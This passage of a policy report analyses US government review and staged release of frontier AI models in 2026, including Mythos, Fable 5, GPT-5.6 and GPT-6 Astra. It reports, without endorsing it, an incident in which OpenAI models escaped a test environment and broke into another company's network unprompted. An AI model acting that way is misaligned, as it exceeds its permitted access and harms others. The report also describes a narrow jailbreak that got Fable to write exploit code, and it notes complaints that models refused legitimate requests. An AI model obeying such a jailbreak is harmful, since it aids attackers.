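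Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, analysed a notch in openness, similar to the one that the EU's partial exemption for open-source models creates. A developer chooses how open to make a model on a scale from 0 to 1. If it falls short of the regulator's threshold θ, it pays a penalty *p*. In their solution, a developer that responds to the rule moves exactly to the threshold and no further. It does this only if

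*p* > θ(δα<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>0</sub> − εα<sub>1</sub> − *c*α<sub>1</sub>)

Here α<sub>0</sub> is the model's original performance, α<sub>1</sub> is its performance after another company has fine-tuned it, δ is the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model, ε is the developer's gain in reputation from openness, and *c* is the cost of hosting. The penalty has to be larger than what openness costs the developer in revenue and release, minus the gain in reputation and the savings on hosting.

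A more capable model brings in more revenue, so a larger penalty is needed to make its developer open it. Qiu and colleagues find that developers of strong models tend to keep them closed and pay the penalty. If the penalty and the openness threshold are both too high, the developer releases nothing. The analysis reduces openness to a single number and leaves out competition between developers, so it is more reliable on the direction of the effect than on its size.

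A threshold can also lead developers to do less than they would have done without it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) proves that a safety requirement set slightly below what firms would have done anyway can make the outcome less safe, because firms settle for minimal compliance. In a staged rollout, a developer that had planned a six-week preview might likewise shorten it to the period officials expect.

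### If nobody knows where the threshold is

Ball also complained in FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration itself, knew the requirements for approval. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which criticises the White House's earlier intervention over Mythos, also says that officials had no concrete thresholds for blocking a model. Executive Order 14409 has since introduced benchmarks, but they are classified.

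When developers don't know exactly where the review threshold is, the expected loss from review rises gradually with model size instead of jumping at one point. If a model would earn 90 without a review and its developer thinks there is a 50% chance that officials will want to review it, its expected value is 75.6, almost the same as the 75 from a model that is certainly exempt. Some developers would take the chance and others would stay well below the likely threshold, so their models would not cluster at any one size. A lack of clustering just below a classified threshold is therefore weak evidence that the review has no effect.

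Developers would also have a reason to ask officials early whether a model would be covered, because an answer is more useful before the final training run than just before launch.

### If rivals have to wait too

The example assumes that the rival's better model arrives on the same date whatever happens to the developer. If the same review delays every rival by a month, the whole six-month window moves back and the developer loses almost nothing except the 1.4. The larger model is then worth 98.6, and the developer has little reason to avoid the review. If the rival's launch moves by only half a month, the larger model is worth 82.6, still more than the smaller one.

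Ball's argument therefore depends on some competitors not having to wait. Under the American framework as reported in August, those competitors include every developer of open-weight models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that the shares of use going to open and closed models in one marketplace change with their relative prices and capabilities, so at least some customers treat them as substitutes.

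Commentators disagree about how many customers would leave. In July Ball argued that open-weight models discourage investment in frontier models. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, replied that free substitutes pose little threat if customers keep paying for frontier capabilities. If they switch instead, he wrote, they have decided that the frontier model is not worth its price. He thinks the best open models may now trail the leading closed ones by quarters rather than years. An open model two quarters behind would arrive at about the time revenue in the example reaches zero anyway, so exempting it would add little to the cost of a one-month delay. An open model only one quarter behind would be a much more serious problem for a developer waiting for clearance.

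### If the review helps sales

Customers may also trust a reviewed model more. In the example, the larger model needs 10% more revenue after the review to match the smaller one. A bank or hospital that cannot test a model's security itself might well pay that much extra for a credible assurance.

An approval is credible only if unsafe models fail to get it. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) proposes a licence that developers pay for and whose value depends on test evidence. In one experiment, the licence cost 15 and its value could grow to 250. A compliant developer reached that maximum, while a non-compliant one could not recover its fee and so had no reason to apply. The American review sets no standard for a model to pass, so customers cannot learn much from knowing that officials have seen a model. If customers treated a review as an endorsement anyway, developers would seek one.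 Some open-weight companies already worry about being left out.

### Reasons to stage a release without a review

A limited preview also lets a developer find faults before most customers encounter them. Anthropic revised Fable and Mythos in September in response to complaints that the first versions cost too much and refused too many legitimate requests. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company said safeguards would now intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions. The complaints came after a release, but a preview might have revealed some of these problems earlier.

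The example roughly shows how long a preview a developer would choose for this reason alone. If the preview again recovers a quarter of the revenue lost during that time, a one-week preview has to raise later revenue by about 6% to pay for itself, a two-week preview by about 13% and a one-month preview by about 33%. A short preview is therefore easy to explain without a government request. A one-month preview is harder to explain, unless the faults would have been very damaging in public or the developer lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone.

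The developer may also want to prevent harm, either for its own sake or because it expects to bear some of that harm through lawsuits and lost trust. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) represents a developer's aim as profit minus the share of harm the developer takes into account. The paper's worked example sets that share to zero. A higher share gives the developer more reason to release a model to selected defenders first, so they can fix weaknesses before attackers use it.

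This helps only if the defenders work quickly. In Commey's model, they gain an exclusive head start only if they put protections in place before the public release and before sophisticated attackers get a comparable model elsewhere. He assumes, for illustration, that these attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute. If defenders need a month on average, his assumptions imply that a one-month window gives them the head start about 61% of the time. A developer that cared enough about those attacks might choose such a window without being asked, and outsiders couldn't tell its release from one that a government had requested.

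## What happened when the US government asked developers to hold models back?

Between April and July 2026, the US government intervened three times to limit who could use new AI models. In April it objected when Anthropic wanted to offer a restricted model to more companies. In June it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models that customers were already using, and two weeks later it asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers. Only the OpenAI request turned a planned general launch into a staged rollout.

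| Model | What the government used | Who had access | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | An objection without legal force | About 50 existing partners, but not about 70 proposed ones | From late April; end date unclear |
| Claude Fable 5 | Export controls | Nobody | 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Export controls | Nobody for two weeks, then more than 100 American organisations | 18 days, from 12 to 30 June |
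| GPT-5.6 | A request without legal force | About 20 approved customers at first | 13 days, from 26 June to 9 July |

### The objection over Mythos Preview

In early April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company had itself decided against a public release, and it offered the model to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing programme. It then planned to add roughly 70 more, for a total of about 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Lowenkron and Anderson reported in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that an official confirmed on 29 April that the administration had told Anthropic it disagreed with the plan.

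The White House was reportedly concerned that the model's cyber capabilities might get into the wrong hands, and that Anthropic didn't have enough computing capacity to serve more customers while also providing Mythos to the government. The second concern has little to do with safety, since it is about the government keeping its priority as a customer.

The objection had no legal basis. Transformer pointed out that Anthropic could in theory have ignored it, and that the government's leverage was the threat of making a poor relationship worse. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Anthropic's models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

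It is unclear when the objection ended, or whether it formally did. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported that Anthropic was still looking to admit more businesses in mid-June, so the objection may have kept some organisations waiting for six weeks or more, though Anthropic could have admitted others in the meantime.

Anthropic had already begun the limited preview before the government got involved, so the government at most slowed the next step. Even that is uncertain, because Anthropic was short of computing capacity and might have had to add customers slowly anyway.

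### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government had already helped test Fable in the weeks before its launch. Government testers, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour.

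Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how their prompts got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Officials tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to an official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

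At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Quartz put the notice period at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

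Transformer argues that officials wanted this result and used export controls because they had no direct power to block a model at home. This is an inference, but it has some support. A rule that kept out only foreigners would not have locked the model down, and an official had said it needed to stay "locked down" until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

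The government restored limited access to Mythos first. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, and to their foreign employees. The list had more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government had now approved almost as many organisations as the 120 it had opposed in April, and for a newer model. The two groups may have had different members, but officials were evidently not worried only about the number of users.

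The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Officials kept a say in who used Mythos 5 even after the legal restriction ended, because Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about when the remaining Glasswing partners, some of them foreign, could have it.

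### The legal basis for the letter

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, in which it privately tells a company that a particular export needs a licence. The department has often sent such letters to American companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* accepts that this power is not new but calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

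The letter cited two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might be diverted to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown identifies several weaknesses in this reasoning. An earlier rule had covered model weights, but the department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. In three opinions, published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had also concluded that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it didn't have that power. The military intelligence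 provision names particular countries, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. A developer might win such a case, but the win could come too late to help much, because a new model earns most of its revenue in its first few months. Anthropic got its models back in under three weeks by negotiating, which is less time than most lawsuits take.

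### What the Fable case shows about cause

The letter clearly caused the shutdown, because Anthropic was selling Fable on Friday afternoon and had to stop that evening. But the shutdown came after launch, so it is poor evidence on whether pre-release review leads developers to stage their releases. Fable was available to everyone at once, both at launch and when it returned. Mythos 5 was already limited to selected partners, and the main change was that the government now had to approve those partners.

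The case probably had more influence on what Anthropic did next. The company had refused to pause a release earlier in June, but on 30 June it promised officials expanded early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security. Officials would be able to test the model and its safeguards before broad release, working alongside Anthropic staff. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, interprets this as an attempt to settle security concerns in advance and avoid another interruption.

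### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release of GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic's models went offline. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to ensure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. By the next day, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Cyber Director's office had asked OpenAI to limit the launch to a small group of partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

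The request did not rest on any legal order, and officials had not yet written the voluntary framework that Executive Order 14409 called for.

The preview began on 26 June with about 20 organisations. Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz. OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan that it shared names and the government gave feedback. It expected the list to grow the following week. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran further tests. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions.

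Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that all three versions of GPT-5.6 would be generally available on 9 July. It immediately began expanding the preview worldwide, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. The general release came 13 days after the preview began, close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had hoped for.

OpenAI objected to the arrangement, saying that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, developers, companies, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It agreed because it believed that a limited preview was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", and because it wanted to help the administration develop a repeatable process for later models.

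This was a sensible choice for a company that expected a short delay if it agreed and something worse if it refused. Anthropic's Fable had been offline for two weeks when the preview began, though OpenAI did not cite this as a reason.

### Would OpenAI have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone?

On launch day, Altman wrote in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress that OpenAI was starting with a limited preview "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". The day before, Politico had reported that OpenAI did not initially plan to restrict the model, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*. Developers rarely state so directly in public what they would have done without a review.

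Altman had a reason to blame the government, since customers were going to be disappointed. OpenAI had also reportedly expected that it might need to stagger the launch, but it could have planned an open launch while knowing that officials might object. Its announcement gave a safety reason for a phased release, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI published it after agreeing to the request and would have wanted to present the preview as useful.

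OpenAI planned two more weeks of human testing before the general release and asked preview customers to help it find safeguards that blocked legitimate work. If Altman's account is right, OpenAI had been willing to launch without waiting for either, so the government's request probably explains both the limit of about 20 customers and nearly all of the 13-day delay. This is the clearest case so far of a review producing a staged rollout.

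### Was this an informal licensing regime?

In April, at the time of the Mythos objection, Dean Ball called the government's approach an "informal, highly improvised licensing regime". After the June interventions, more people agreed with him. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was turning existing legal powers into "a backdoor licensing regime".

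Most of these critics object more to the lack of procedure than to government control. The government published no criteria for holding a model back and offered no appeal, which would make it easy to favour one company over another. Just Security noted that some people suspected the government of singling out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

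Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received approval to release the model, but a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that any testing was voluntary and that companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models.

This is hard to reconcile with what happened to Fable. Anthropic turned down a request to pause, and the government then imposed a legal licence requirement. This is the only one of the three interventions in which a developer is known to have refused, so it is the best available test of how voluntary the requests were. But it is only one case, and the government might have treated another company more gently. Anthropic was already on bad terms with the administration, and a senior official blamed its "recklessness" in responding to the vulnerability,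 according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

The security reasons also need to be taken seriously. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy Anthropic's models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Mayer Brown doubts the legal argument but thinks the models' reported offensive abilities gave this fear a factual basis. Five senators who criticised the interventions as opaque and unpredictable also accepted that the administration may have been responding to real dangers. Their letter, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), cites an incident in July in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network without being told to.

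But even if a model is dangerous in general, a particular jailbreak may not be an emergency. Anthropic tested Amazon's technique on other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position (Freifeld, 2026). Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

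Judging by the public evidence, officials had good reason to worry about models with these abilities, but a weak case for a measure that took Fable away from everyone. The government's own evidence, which it has not published, might be more alarming. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to all developers would essentially halt new frontier releases, because every company's safeguards have some narrow weakness.

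Part of the difficulty is that companies and governments have no agreed standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on added ability.

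"Licensing" therefore describes the practice of June and July 2026 better than "voluntary". It was unusual licensing, though, because developers could not look up the requirements. The senators asked the administration to explain its standards, its legal authority and what appeals were open to companies, and they called for Congress to set a framework.

### Later releases under the August framework

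In July, officials seemed to be planning to keep control over limited previews. CNBC reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the government would have to explicitly approve the partners in future previews. The report linked this to Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse through which companies and officials were to find and fix software vulnerabilities. It relied on anonymous sources, and a White House official again denied that the government approves releases.

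In early August the leading developers agreed to the voluntary framework at a White House meeting, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). They have since released several more frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. It is unclear whether government access delayed or narrowed any of these releases.

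Outsiders cannot tell from launch dates alone whether a government review delayed a model. Suppose a developer plans to launch on 1 November and gives officials the model on 1 October, while its own staff are still testing safeguards. The review takes a month but delays nothing. Another developer might have been ready to launch on 1 October but waited a month for officials to finish, so its model would also come out on 1 November.

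The effect on GPT-5.6 was easy to see because the request became public a day before the launch and Altman described the original plan. A developer that expects a review can include it in the schedule, as Anthropic's promises of 30 June imply it will. The review could then lengthen the schedule without causing the developer to cancel a launch. Measuring the effect on later models would require the dates when each model was ready and when its developer gave it to the government.

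## Would developers have staged their releases without a review?

Developers would probably have staged their releases without a review, at least for models that are unusually good at hacking. They did so in 2019 and again in early 2026, before Executive Order 14409 existed. GPT-5.6 is the main exception, since Altman said OpenAI had planned an open launch. The reason for staging is hardest to identify for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, because the company's own rules and a government review applied to it at about the same time.

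### GPT-2

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest of the four versions, which had 124 million parameters; the largest had 1.5 billion. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributed the decision to "concerns about malicious applications" and called it an experiment in responsible disclosure. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that the company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. No law required OpenAI to withhold them, and the European Commission did not propose the AI Act until two years later.

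OpenAI released the next two sizes in May and August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, four outside research organisations studied the model, and OpenAI watched online forums for signs of abuse. Solaiman and colleagues saw people discussing misuse but found no sign that anyone was writing code to carry it out. They thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion. They also warned that state-backed groups were the most likely to misuse GPT-2 and the hardest to observe.

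The other findings were mixed. In a Cornell survey, readers rated the credibility of the largest model's text 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next size down, a small difference that made OpenAI more willing to publish. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, a rate the company considered too low to rely on alone.

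These findings don't fully explain why the last stage lasted until November. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Other developers then released larger models, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a "test case of a full staged release process". By that point, withholding the largest version can't have protected the public much.

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that researchers in language processing mostly thought GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. The digital rights group EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could continue sustainably only if developers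 considered how people might misuse their models.

OpenAI had also chosen its own research partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board should decide who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing access after publishing an unflattering report.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic had a much more concrete reason to restrict Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anyone with the model could have used such flaws to attack computers before their owners had fixed them. Anthropic therefore limited access to 11 launch partners, such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or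 maintain critical software. It did not plan to make this model generally available, but hoped to release other models of the same class once it had better safeguards.

Anthropic's own rules did not require the restriction. In the system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic says the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. In *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, Carvão (2026) called the restriction a departure from how companies had previously released closed frontier models.

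The government was involved to some extent, as government organisations were among the outside testers and Anthropic had been discussing the model's cyber capabilities with US officials before the launch. No public evidence shows that officials asked for the restriction, but they later objected when Anthropic wanted to widen access. On 2 June, about five weeks after the White House confirmed its opposition, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations after working with the government and others.

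### OpenAI's tiers for cyber work

OpenAI dealt with a similar risk by restricting certain abilities instead of the whole model. It started this programme, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), on 5 February, four months before the executive order. OpenAI chose this approach because a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a defender or an attacker. Users who verified their identity would meet fewer refusals.

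In April, OpenAI added higher tiers and released GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests, only to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access that existed by May. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write a working exploit for a published vulnerability. With trusted access, the same model writes one for testing but won't run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber will also run it against a live target for authorised work.

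Anthropic and OpenAI made very different choices within a week of each other, and no rule required either choice. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access, while OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes a plan to give access to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. OpenAI wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". A review that limits a model to a few dozen customers would have changed little for Anthropic in April but a great deal for OpenAI, as such a review did with GPT-5.6 in June.

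### The delay and rollout of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" cyber level of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if it can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working exploits for them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and said it would test the model with government agencies.

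OpenAI confirmed the designation on 1 September. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release over "the past several weeks" while it strengthened its protections. On 3 September, OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations. According to SiliconANGLE, they came from Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity research. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026), said paying ChatGPT users and software developers would follow "over the coming days". The most advanced cyber functions remained limited to a small group of testers for longer.

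OpenAI's framework required it to hold Astra back until the protections were ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, since updated) quotes the relevant rules. OpenAI may not deploy a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development. The rules don't cover giving selected organisations access a few days early, so that step was either OpenAI's own choice or a response to the government. Limiting the most advanced cyber functions is easier to explain as one of the safeguards.

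OpenAI's 1 September post explaining the delay doesn't mention a government review, but Altman confirmed the next day that the administration had reviewed Astra. He called the process voluntary and added, "But we of course did it", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

The public record suggests that OpenAI itself decided to delay Astra. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans. But the timing is also consistent with a delay caused by government review. The first customers got Astra 27 days after the August announcement, nearly as long as the government's 30-day window, and OpenAI has not published its original launch date or when it gave officials the model.

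### Capacity, marketing and liability

A company that lacks computing capacity has to limit access, whatever it thinks about safety. For example, Altman said "We're out of GPUs" after the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, according to Futurism, and BitDegree quotes him as saying that OpenAI had better models it couldn't offer for lack of capacity.

A shortage of computing capacity cannot explain GPT-2's staged release, because people downloaded the model and ran it on their own machines. It might partly explain Glasswing, since Anthropic was short of computing capacity in April. But a company that was only rationing would sell to whoever paid most, and Anthropic instead promised up to $100 million in free usage and invited maintainers of open-source software, who often have little money, to apply. For Astra, a few days is too short to build new data centres but long enough to spread out a surge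 of new users. OpenAI also runs extra monitoring on Astra at "significant compute cost" (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), so safety measures can also use up capacity.

Critics called OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 marketing, and that charge applies at least as well to a model whose developer calls it too dangerous to release. But the evidence of danger was much better in 2026. Software maintainers had fixed the flaws that Anthropic described in detail, and Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones by early June. The independent programmer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, contrasts OpenAI's general caution about an unfamiliar technology in 2019 with the specific threat from Mythos.

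The publicity would also have been expensive, because Anthropic offered the public no model of this class until Fable 5 on 9 June, nine weeks later. In the worked example with a six-month window, a two-month delay costs more than half of a model's revenue. Marketing is a more plausible motive for a preview that lasts days, as Astra's was meant to, because the company still gets much of the attention but loses few sales.

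Liability is harder to assess as a motive. A developer whose model helped someone break into a hospital might face lawsuits, and identity checks would help it show that it had been careful. OpenAI's tiers are consistent with this motive, but equally consistent with wanting to prevent the break-in. None of the companies' announcements about these programmes mentions lawsuits.

Developers may also copy each other. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google "independently concluded" that they should restrict their most cyber-capable versions to vetted users. "Independently" is probably too strong, since each could see what the others were doing. In 2019, Hugging Face and the developers of GROVER, a news-writing model, explicitly followed OpenAI's approach to GPT-2.

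### Staging a release because a rule might come

A developer may stage a release voluntarily because it expects regulation. A careful launch might persuade officials that they don't need a rule, or make them less likely to intervene against that model. ACM SIGAI (2019), the AI group of a professional society for computing, thought OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 raised questions about regulation and self-regulation.

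In the worked example, a two-week preview that recovers a quarter of the lost revenue costs the developer about 11 of its 100 units. Suppose an open launch carries a 40% chance of a government order stopping sales for the first month, and a preview removes this risk. The order would cost 30.6 units, so the expected loss from an open launch is about 12. The developer would choose the preview even though no official had asked for it, and the decision would look purely voluntary to an outsider.

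Company safety frameworks have a similar history. OpenAI published its own in December 2023, the year Altman first testified before Congress. He told Axios he had expected lawmakers to set up a basic framework for advanced AI at that time. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, according to METR. OpenAI wrote the rule that delayed Astra, but it could have faced a penalty under California's SB 53 for breaking it, so the delay was only partly voluntary.

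A company can still rewrite its framework. Axios reports that Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of models it could not control, but weakened the commitment in February 2026. In the new text, the company argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe. A review that applied to every developer would weaken that argument, so it might keep competition from eroding voluntary caution.

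It is also plausible, though nobody involved has confirmed it, that officials modeled the executive order on what a company was already doing. President Trump signed the order eight weeks after the Glasswing announcement, and it describes much the same sequence, with defenders of critical systems getting a model before the public. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) says that Mythos's capabilities prompted regulatory scrutiny. If officials did follow the company's practice, a later release that follows the order may look like compliance when the developer would have staged it anyway.

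### How to tell the causes apart

If a review causes staged rollouts, they should first appear when the rule takes effect, each end when officials finish reviewing the model, and occur only for models the rule covers.

| Model | Staged before the June 2026 order? | What ended the limited stage? | Within the American framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Yes | OpenAI's own schedule | No framework existed |
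| Mythos Preview | Yes | No general release; partners moved to a lasting access tier | No framework existed at launch |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber | Yes | No known general release | No framework existed at launch |
| GPT-5.6 | No | Government clearance | Officials had not yet written it |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | Apparently OpenAI's own schedule | Very probably |

Developers were staging releases before the order, but OpenAI changed the sequence of its launches afterwards. In the spring, it released GPT-5.5 broadly and about two weeks later gave GPT-5.5-Cyber to selected defenders. In September, it gave Astra to selected organisations before everyone else. The order could explain the change because it puts partners ahead of the public, but so could Astra's abilities, since it was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level.

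If developers saw the review rule coming, the fact that they staged releases before it is also weaker evidence that they would have done so without it. This hardly affects GPT-2, but it matters more for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic was already talking to officials.

The end date of GPT-5.6's limited stage fits a review best. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI opened the model to the public after getting what the company called a green light from the government. Astra fits less well. On 2 September, Altman spoke of the review as already done, so the limited stage that began the next day was probably not spent waiting for officials to finish. Officials might still have asked for that stage, because the order places a limited stage after the review. Anthropic's restrictions have outlasted any known review. In October, the company began moving Glasswing's members into one of three access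 tiers for security professionals.

Z.AI staged its release of GLM-5.3 even though the American framework, as reported in August, did not cover open-weight models. This counts against the idea that developers stage only covered models. Even a perfect match between coverage and staging would be weak evidence that review causes staging, because officials select models that are very good at hacking, and those models also worry their developers most.

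Cases in which the government and the developer disagree are more informative. OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 openly and the government was not, so the preview can be attributed to the government. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview when no rule required it, so that decision was mainly the company's. Astra is less informative because both the government and the developer had reasons to hold it back. A future model that is dangerous in biology but ordinary at hacking would be a useful case, because only cyber capability triggers the order. If its developer staged the release anyway, the order would be an unlikely cause.

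It would be even more informative if the government dropped the framework while models kept improving. Developers that stage releases for their own reasons would continue, while those that do it for the government would have reason to return to open launches.

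## Do companies launch first, or only, where review is lighter?

Companies sometimes launch AI products in the United States months before they launch them in the European Union, or never launch them in the EU. The laws behind these decisions have mostly concerned privacy or competition, and no company in the well-known cases clearly blamed the safety testing that the EU's AI Act requires. Medical products have needed approval before sale for much longer, and companies have often launched them first where the rules were lighter.

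### How often Europe gets a model late

The most thorough count is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), a report by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and 7% reached the UK later or not at all.

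The researchers found 68 delays and non-releases across the two markets, and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies had trained on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video had more trouble than text models. Nine cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing capacity or limited language support. The researchers had to infer all these causes from public sources, and a company may blame a law rather than admit that its product isn't ready.

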